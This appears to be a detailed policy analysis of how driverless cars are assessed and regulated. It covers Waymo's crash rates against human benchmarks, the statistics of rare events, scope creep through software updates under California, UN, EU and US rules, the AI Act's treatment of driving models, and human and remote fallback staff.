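Measuring how often common events happen takes far fewer miles than measuring rare ones. In the mailing-list reply *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

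Distance is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2016. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and its total three months later was 271.3 million. At that pace the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But a company can collect driverless miles on this scale only after it has permission to operate, so those miles can't support its first approval.

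### Waymo's record to June 2026

The latest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. It covers driverless miles in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo's crashes come from reports that a federal order requires companies to file, and are counted regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and official mileage from the same areas, excluding motorways.

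| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals here allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the human benchmark rate, which they treat as exact. The last row has only three crashes, so a few more would change its percentage noticeably.

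Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, separately compared Waymo with human drivers. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in the same cities except Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

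Both comparisons depend partly on Waymo, which files the crash reports and supplies the mileage. It has legal reasons to report fully, because NHTSA can investigate gaps, but companies don't always comply. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes how a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash.

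These results also apply to only one company. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes other companies by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. That method can show that relatively few of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether the fleet crashes less often than people do.

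### Disputes over the human benchmark

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Critics can fairly call beating this average a low standard, and the new UN regulation sets a different one, that of a competent and careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but say that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

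Some of the human crashes might be due to older cars rather than worse driving. Waymo addressed this in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The larger disputes are about unreported crashes and the choice of roads. Their effect is visible in the two studies' figures for people, in injury crashes per million miles:

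| City | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate found by Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Waymo raises the human rate because federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. The same correction, dividing by 0.68, raises Teoh and colleagues' rates to 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in those cities. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

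Teoh and colleagues accounted for under-reporting by filtering the companies' crashes instead of adjusting the human figures. They read the crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They judged 78% of 736 crashes, from all companies, too minor for a police call. These judgments are subjective, but they counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the robotaxis look worse.

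In San Francisco, the correction raises 1.27 only to 1.87, still far below 6.71. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense districts with many crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars didn't operate. Waymo's method better matches the streets where its cars drive, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model of how risk varies across the city.

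Waymo's newest injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, is about 55% below the lower human average of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo because its rate includes every alleged injury, while the human average includes only those reported to police. The two rates also cover different years. The choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage, but the choices made here don't remove it.

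Part of the reduction in injuries may be due to robotaxis often being empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. But Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, so empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, which was as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

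### Too few deaths to count

Waymo doesn't compare fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically meaningful result. It counts them with serious-injury crashes instead.

The 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied included no fatal crashes, but that is too little driving to show that the fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

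At a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, the event-free distance needed is about 136 million miles, half of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Kalra and Paddock's rate is based on deaths on all American roads, while the 2.2 rate is based on vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Waymo's 271 million miles are about twice the shorter distance and just under the longer one, but the rule applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, which would have to be checked before using it on the whole record.

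Waymo also offers indirect evidence from reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which it simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and because they cover only crashes that human drivers had, they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

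### One average, many conditions

An overall crash rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by the miles driven there:

> overall rate = (share of miles in A × rate in A) + (share of miles in B × rate in B) + …

A condition that makes up a tiny share of a fleet's miles barely affects its overall crash rate. For example, a hypothetical fleet might drive 100 million miles in dry cities with 67 injury crashes, the same rate as Waymo's, and then half a million miles in snow with none. Its overall rate would be 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which looks excellent.

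For snow alone, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 0.5 million, or 6 crashes per million miles, which is nine times the dry rate. If the true rate in snow were 6, the expected number of crashes there would have been three, and the fleet's overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.70. But if the fleet then expanded until a fifth of its miles were in snow, its overall rate would rise to about 1.7. The fleet would need about 4.5 million crash-free miles in snow to bring the upper limit for snow down to the dry rate.

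Waymo's early record in Austin shows that half a million miles can be too few to tell whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles there, a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could have been far lower or far higher than the human one. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own comparison, had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

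Some conditions are missing from the record. Waymo says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall and that its comparison covers only surface streets because it has few motorway miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are similarly cautious because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

For other conditions, crash records lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may spend more time on slow streets. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can compare their crash rates on faster roads. The benchmark also can't adjust for time of day, though people crash more often late at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, but this doesn't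 show that the cars drive worse at night.

Even within one city, the average combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Many of the front-to-rear crashes probably involve people driving into the back of a robotaxi. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in two crashes and were rear-ended in 13.

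The software version is also a condition. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases and argues that recent versions account for most of them because the fleet has grown so fast. The combined rate could still hide a fault in the newest version. The school-bus case showed that this can happen with a fault that causes no collisions.

### Letting earlier miles count

Evidence that a car reliably notices pedestrians in dry weather is relevant to how it will perform in snow, so ignoring that evidence seems too strict. Bayesian methods can use it to set a prior, a statement of which failure rates are plausible before the car drives in snow, and then update the prior with the car's record in snow.

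One simple way to build the prior is to count each dry mile as some fraction of a snow mile. For the invented fleet, a weight of 1% turns 100 million dry miles and 67 crashes into the equivalent of 1 million snow miles and 0.67 crashes. Adding the half million real snow miles gives these limits, if every rate was equally plausible before the fleet drove at all:

| Weight given to a dry mile | 95% upper limit in snow (crashes per million miles) |
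|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| 1% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.2 |
| Full | 0.8 |

The road data are the same in every row, but the limit falls more than sevenfold because of an assumption about how much dry streets resemble snowy ones. Half a million miles without a crash provide very little evidence for or against that assumption. If falling snow interferes with the sensors in a way that rain never did, the limit in the last row is badly wrong.

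Engineers can give reasons for a weight. They might test the sensors in a snow chamber, compare braking on a frozen track with the software's predictions, and find that only the stopping distance has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby made a similar argument earlier about aircraft, that confidence in a design lets a given number of failure-free hours support a prediction over a longer period.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tried to derive the weights from data, for insurers who must set a price before a robotaxi service reaches a new city. The preprint uses 648 Waymo crashes and an estimated 116 million miles from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. A standard actuarial formula, which the full method extends, combines a city's own record with the average of all four:

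> estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

The weight on a city's own crash rate, Z, grows with the amount of local evidence. Austin had the fewest miles and a Z of about 0.12. Its own rate was 10.2 reported crashes per million miles and the average was 5.6, so Austin's estimate was about 6.1. Phoenix had the most miles and a Z of 0.46.

Jang then adds a measure of similarity between cities, so that the estimate for a new city draws most on data from the cities it resembles. A small neural network learns the measure from road layouts, census data and human crash records. It rates Boston as similar to San Francisco, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix.

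Jang tested the similarity measure by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Allowing crash rates to differ between cities worked far better than assuming a single rate everywhere, but using the measure worked no better than treating all the cities as equally similar. Simulations suggested that, even if the measure were correct, Jang would need about twelve cities to detect a benefit reliably.

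The forecasts for new cities are even weaker. Boston's is 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 8.3. The central figures for Boston, Denver and Miami are all below 2.9, the lowest rate observed in the four cities, probably because the forecasts assume an average software version, while the version that drove most of the miles had a crash rate about six times as high in the fitted model.

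Jang's model also includes rain and fog but not snow, although Boston and Denver both have snowy winters. Adding more warm cities to the data wouldn't correct this. Because the measure is based on human crashes, it groups places that are similarly dangerous for human drivers, but these may not be similarly dangerous for a driving system. Before counting miles driven in one setting towards another, an assessor would therefore need evidence that the two are alike for the system being assessed.

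### What a good record says about general capability

Critics of bounded certification argue that safe driving needs a general understanding of people and objects. Waymo replies that its cars regularly encounter challenging situations, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and couldn't have such low crash rates if they handled these situations badly.

The reply is sound for situations that are common enough. Something that happens once in a million miles would have happened about 270 times in Waymo's record. If it had caused an injury every time, Waymo would have had more injury crashes than the 183 it had from all causes, so the cars must get through most such situations without hurting anyone. But something that happens once in 100 million miles would have happened about three times, and the cars could have failed every time without visibly changing the overall rate.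 The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who had landed beneath it after another driver hit her, and that kind of event could be this rare.

A good driving record shows that the system was competent enough for the conditions it drove in. The record measures the whole service, including maps, sensors and remote staff, so it can't show whether a model trained only on driving would have been sufficient.

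The driving record also doesn't show what else a model can do. The fact that robotaxis drove 271 million miles without hacking another computer does not put a low limit on their ability to do so. In the 3 ÷ n rule, n must count only occasions on which the event could have happened, and there were no such occasions if the model's only outputs were steering and braking.

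## How a driving system's scope grows after approval

An authority approves a driving system for stated conditions, using evidence about the version that exists at the time. The maker then usually wants to operate it in new places, have fewer staff monitor it, improve its software and find other uses for the model. This growth becomes scope creep when it goes beyond what anyone has assessed.

### Four kinds of growth

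Growth into new places and conditions is the easiest kind to see. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a much larger driverless area for Waymo, covering more of the San Francisco Bay Area and Southern California. Waymo needed this approval because its permit named the areas where its cars could drive.

A system's scope also grows when people stop supervising it, even if it stays on the same streets. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch the driving. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in some cars with no employee on board. A safety case that relied on the employee to catch mistakes would no longer hold for those cars. Texas had passed a law requiring state authorisation for driverless services but hadn't yet begun to apply it, so Tesla didn't need the state's approval to make the change.

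New software can change how a car behaves without changing where it drives or who watches it. For example, Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 led some cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo decided on its own to install it, and NHTSA opened an investigation about eight weeks later.

A developer can also reuse all or part of a driving model for other work. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that the methods the company had developed for driving, including a learned simulator, carried over to its humanoid robot, Optimus. His statement doesn't establish that Optimus runs a network copied from a car. Other companies share models between driving and robotics. NVIDIA offers Cosmos-Reason, the backbone of its Alpamayo driving models, to robot developers, and the carmaker Xiaomi trained MiMo-Embodied for both robots and driving.

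A driving system can gain new uses within the same car. The driving model might start answering passengers' questions, or the operator might sell street footage from the car's cameras. The car could still drive exactly as before, so the change wouldn't appear in crash figures.

### What California's permits control

California revised its rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The text, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the changes for which a company needs the DMV's approval in advance:

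- operating at a different SAE level
- using a new type of road
- raising the top speed by more than 15 mph above the one on the permit
- driving in a new area
- removing a restricted condition, such as fog or snow
- adding a different make or model of vehicle
- changing the days or hours of operation

The company has to submit an updated safety case, which the DMV may show to outside experts. It must also drive at least 25,000 test miles across the ODD it wants to use, or 250,000 for heavy lorries. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 25,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates above 120 per million miles, about 80 times the human average that Teoh and colleagues found. The test miles can therefore expose obvious problems, but most of the argument that the system is safe has to come from the safety case.

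Under the speed rule, a company with a permit for 35 mph could raise the top speed to 50 mph without a new application, if nothing else on the list changed. A car braking at 4 m/s² would then need about 62 metres to stop instead of 31. The company couldn't later add another 15 mph without a new application, because the limit applies to the total increase over the speed on the permit.

Software changes are not on the list. The rules require companies to make updates available when safety or a change in traffic law calls for them, and leave validation to the companies. If a private owner hasn't installed an available update, the company must prevent the system from driving on public roads. This keeps old faults from remaining in use, but it also lets new software reach every car without the DMV examining it.

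The DMV has some control over what a new version can do, because it can immediately suspend a company's permit if the company deploys cars with autonomous functions it didn't disclose in its application. But this rule might not cover a new model that performs the same functions in the same ODD. The permits also don't expire, so the DMV has no scheduled occasion to review the system again.

The California DMV can also reduce a system's scope. It may limit the area, hours or number of cars, or require a person on board, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet. Since July 2026, police who see an apparent traffic violation have been able to issue a notice, and the company must respond to it within 72 hours, Inside Global Tech reports. These powers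 would have helped the DMV respond to a fault like the one involving school buses, but only after cars had started making the mistake.

### How type approval handles software updates

Countries that use type approval have a procedure for software updates. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires makers to show an authority that they can manage updates properly, and to renew the resulting certificate at least every three years. Before each update, the maker works out whether it affects anything an authority has approved. The maker can go ahead if it doesn't, but otherwise returns to the authority, which decides whether to require new evidence or tests.

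The maker gives the approved software an identifier, called RXSWIN, so that changes can be traced. According to Glama's *UN R156*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, an RXSWIN represents the software that contributes to the characteristics approved under a particular UN regulation. The software for automated lane keeping, which Regulation No. 157 covers, therefore has an R157SWIN. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to record such identifiers in approval documents under about a dozen regulations.

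The identifier shows that software has changed, but not how much the change matters. Retraining a neural network can change every weight and hardly affect the driving, or change only a few and alter how the car responds to school buses. The maker therefore has to judge how important an update is from the car's behaviour, and does so before the authority does.

Under these rules, an authority might well have asked for new tests of Waymo's August release, because it changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Those tests would have revealed the fault only if one of them included a school bus waiting with its signals on.

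The new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, will add checks on the maker. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* reports that authorities will examine the maker's strategy for software updates as part of the approval. The first approval therefore includes a judgement about how the maker will handle future versions. After approval, makers must report safety-relevant software issues, among other events.

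Governments haven't settled how large an update must be before the authority reassesses the car. In May 2026, a list of further work for the UN group that drafted the regulation included "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the Netherlands proposed that makers run an AI management system covering training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim of the proposal is to avoid the need for re-approval of model updates.

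This proposal is practical because a developer may retrain its model every few weeks, and repeating the full assessment each time would delay repairs as well as new features. But a developer can follow its process and still release a bad model, as Waymo did with the school-bus fault. An authority could reduce this risk by auditing the process and running its own short set of tests on each major release.

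Britain has raised a related question about installing one driving system in many types of car. A paper of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with some parts. This would avoid repeated assessments, but a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it might be unclear who is legally responsible for what. The paper suggests that the makers would still validate the system in actual vehicles. That seems necessary, since a system tuned for one car's brakes and camera positions may drive another car less well.

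### The latest European and American steps

Since 2022, the European Union has let makers sell driverless vehicles for specific uses, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* removed this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission describes valet parking as the first use for which it is lifting the limit, so others may follow.

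A limit on the number of cars restricts how many can share a fault, which an ODD doesn't do. A fault that causes one injury a year in 1,500 cars would cause about 100 in 150,000 cars used in the same way, even if every car stayed within its ODD. The new rules replace the limit with further tests, such as checking whether the car stops for a small object just beyond a bend or at the foot of a ramp.

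The European Commission also requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. A car park operator that opened a new level with a steeper ramp would have to follow that process, even if the software stayed the same. The provision doesn't say that an authority must approve every change, although the ordinary rules of type approval still apply.

In the United States, a company that certifies compliance with existing federal standards needs no federal approval for any of the four kinds of growth. If its vehicle can't meet a standard, the company needs an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions to it. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles.

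*Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving* explains that NHTSA is also replacing guidance from 2017. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and improvements after deployment among the possible topics of the new guidance. Like the 2017 guidance, it will be voluntary. NHTSA still controls the growth of a system's scope mainly through investigations and recalls, which start after something has gone wrong.

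| Kind of growth | California permit | UN type approval | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New places or conditions | DMV approves first | Maker returns to the authority if the approved ODD changes | Company decides |
| Less human supervision | DMV approves a change of SAE level first | Maker returns to the authority if an approved function changes | Company decides |
| New software or model | Company decides, unless the change triggers another rule | Maker checks first; authority reviews changes that affect the approval | Company decides; recall if defective |
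| Reuse outside the car | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by vehicle rules |

### Who checked each step of Waymo's expansion

Waymo's growth since early 2025 shows how much the answer depends on the state and the type of change:

| Step | Who assessed it beforehand |
|---|---|
| Public service in Austin, March 2025 | Waymo; Texas then required no official assessment of the driving |
| Public service in Atlanta, June 2025 | Waymo; Georgia required none either |
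| New prediction software, August 2025 | Waymo |
| Motorway trips for the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, November 2025 | State authorities in California; Waymo in Phoenix |
| First school-bus fix, November 2025 | Waymo; NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether it worked |
| Larger driverless area in California, November 2025 | DMV |

Official review lets somebody outside the company refuse an expansion before it happens. When Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts in Austin, the Texas authorities had no permit tied to an ODD that they could narrow. But the table doesn't show that review made Waymo's cars safer. Waymo opened in Austin without such a review and, by its own comparison, has far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. The school-bus fault would also have fallen outside California's list, which doesn't include software.

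### Where European law separates narrow from general models

Vehicle rules cover where and how a car drives. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also has rules for AI models, under which it matters legally whether a driving model is general. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems.

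The Act's definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so connecting a model only to a car's steering and brakes doesn't make it legally narrow. Of the three senses of "narrow" used here, the definition is closest to narrowness in capability.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria can still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but the final interpretation is up to the courts.

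Waymo's research planners fall outside the definition on both counts, since they used around 10²⁰ FLOP and produce only movements. A large vision-language-action model is harder to classify. If it outputs only trajectories, it does not meet the rule of thumb, though someone might recover its ability to write. If it also explains its decisions in words, its developer would have to argue that it can do little except drive, and poor scores on general tests would only weakly support that claim.

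The Act treats the car differently from the model. It classifies AI used as a safety component in many regulated products as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. Under Article 2, however, most of these duties do not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments, which postponed the high-risk duties, therefore make little immediate difference to a driving system.

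### Who owes which duties for a fine-tuned driving model

Suppose a laboratory trains a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Another company fine-tunes it for driving on 300 billion tokens, and a carmaker installs the result in a car for sale in Europe. (All the numbers are invented.)

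As the provider of a general-purpose model, the laboratory has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The first two duties generally do not apply if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. If the model were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act would presume that it poses systemic risks, and the laboratory would have further duties, including evaluating and reducing those risks.

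The driving company probably owes none of these duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. Here, the threshold is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the fine-tuning takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of the original training computation.

The carmaker must obtain type approval and show that the car drives safely within its ODD. If it had also trained the general model, it would have the laboratory's duties too, because the Act's recitals treat installing one's own model in a product for sale as placing the model on the market. If the car has an assistant that talks to passengers, the Act also requires the assistant's provider to make sure passengers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

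None of these duties requires anyone to test what the finished driving model can still do outside driving. The laboratory documents the original model, and the vehicle authority examines the driving. This division of work may be reasonable while the model stays in the car. But if the driving company later sells the same model to a robot manufacturer, neither the laboratory's documents nor the car's approval shows how the model behaves in a robot.

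### Do written limits prevent scope creep?

Calling a driving system narrow may make each later expansion look like a small change to a familiar machine. A company might add a district, then a few night hours, then a retrained network, without anyone reassessing the whole system. If an authority ignored any update that raised the crash rate by less than 2%, fifty such updates could make the rate almost 2.7 times as high (1.02⁵⁰) without triggering an assessment.

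Road data would be slow to reveal the individual steps. Waymo's record to June 2026 contained 183 injury crashes, and chance alone commonly moves a count of that size by 7% or more. To catch a gradual decline, an authority would have to compare each release with the version it approved, not just with the previous release. California's speed rule already does this by measuring every increase from the figure on the permit.

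Supporters of bounded certification can answer that this comparison is possible only because someone wrote the limits down. A 55 mph trip in snow clearly falls outside a permit limited to 35 mph, dry weather and specific streets. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent list, so it is much harder to tell when people have started using it for something nobody assessed. On this view, a written ODD is the best available protection against scope creep, and states without ODD-based permits should copy California.

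Experience so far supports this answer for growth in places, speeds, hours and supervision, which an authority can describe in words and check from outside the car. It supports the answer much less for software changes and reuse of the model. The operational design domain (ODD) can stay the same while the model inside the car changes completely, and it does not apply to a copy of the model in a robot.

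An authority could deal with part of this by adding two items to the permit. The first would identify the model version and the changes that require fresh tests. The second would list everything else the model does in the car, such as talking to passengers. A company that used the model for a new task in the car would then need to amend its permit, as it does when it enters a new city. Uses outside the car would still need a separate assessment under the rules that apply to them.

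## Human drivers and remote staff as the fallback

A driving system designed for a narrow range of conditions will eventually meet something outside them, such as a flooded motorway or a junction with no working signals. Sometimes stopping is enough, but otherwise a person has to work out what to do. In a Level 3 car this is the person in the driver's seat, and in a robotaxi it is usually a remote employee. In both cases, the maker relies on a person's general understanding to cover what the system lacks.

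### Driver takeover at Level 3

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the procedure for automated lane keeping systems. These drive on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text, in force since January 2021, stopped at 60 km/h. The amended one allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. A driver takeover goes as follows:

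1. The system detects a limit. If it knows of the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask for help early enough that the car could still stop before getting there. For roadworks, a fallen load or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. It issues a "transition demand", which combines a visual signal with a sound or a physical warning such as vibration. It also shuts off any film or game on the car's screens.
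3. It keeps driving while it waits. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and must include a physical signal.
4. The person takes hold of the steering wheel. The system hands over once it has checked that the person is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze.
5. If nobody responds, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It turns on the hazard lights, aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and stops in its lane or somewhere safer if it can get there. After a severe failure it may begin at once.

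At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 metres while braking.

The system must also monitor the person for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected at least two in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. Someone who fell asleep might therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop (30 seconds before the warning, 15 during it and 10 after the transition demand).

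A slow human response is less dangerous than it sounds, because the regulation requires the system to handle sudden dangers itself. The system has to brake for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and keep driving safely while it waits for a response. A delay should therefore lead to a stopped car rather than a crash. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard, and a driver who takes the wheel quickly and steers badly may do more harm than one who sleeps through the request.

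### How quickly people respond, and how well

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was a little under 3 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. People took longer if they had been looking at something other than the road, and longer still if they were holding a device such as a phone. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, but most owners of a Level 3 car won't have practised so recently.

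The average response time is a poor guide to how many cars will end up stationary on the motorway, because that depends on the slow drivers. Suppose the car allows 10 seconds for a response, and 95 drivers in 100 respond in 3 seconds while the other five need 15. The average is 3.6 seconds, but in 10,000 requests the car will start to stop 500 times before anyone has taken over.

In experiments, some drivers take much longer than the median to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for people with no other task and 6 seconds for people with one. In both conditions, the slowest person took more than 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also found that factors that raise the average takeover time tend to widen the spread, so distraction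 delays the slowest drivers most.

Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they are able to drive well. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that people needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. The UN regulation requires a check that the driver is looking at the road. A camera can do this, but it can't establish whether the driver has understood why they need to take over.

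### When the car doesn't ask

At Level 2 the driver has to notice, without being prompted, when the system reaches its limit. A separate United Nations regulation covers these systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems, and requires that they do not impair the driver's control of the car. However, drivers have little reason to keep watching a system that rarely makes mistakes. The time they have to respond also starts when the hazard appears, which is earlier than at Level 3, so the time they take to look up leaves less time to brake.

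NHTSA analysed 467 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what Autopilot let drivers do. Tesla had by then recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and the agency opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

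These crash counts don't account for mileage, so they can't show whether Autopilot crashed more often than unassisted drivers. They do show that a competent driver with a legal duty to watch is an unreliable safeguard. A safety case that assumes an attentive driver needs evidence from ordinary owners after months of use, because volunteers in a simulator know they are being studied.

### What remote staff do

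A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over. When its software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a query to a remote assistance centre, where an employee looks at the camera images and responds. The employee may also suggest a path. After a robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Remote staff don't usually drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its remote staff do not watch particular cars continuously, and that the driving system can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist American Waymo team could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla, by contrast, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

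*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, says that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo does publish its staffing. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

Those figures rule out remote driving, since one person can't steer 43 cars, but remote help could still be frequent. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer one question for about every three miles driven. The true rate must be lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

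Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, has said of driverless cars that "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them" out of sight. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, uses this remark to argue that Waymo's cars are not fully autonomous. Karpathy added that he knew nothing about Waymo's specifics, so his remark is weak evidence of how much Waymo's staff do.

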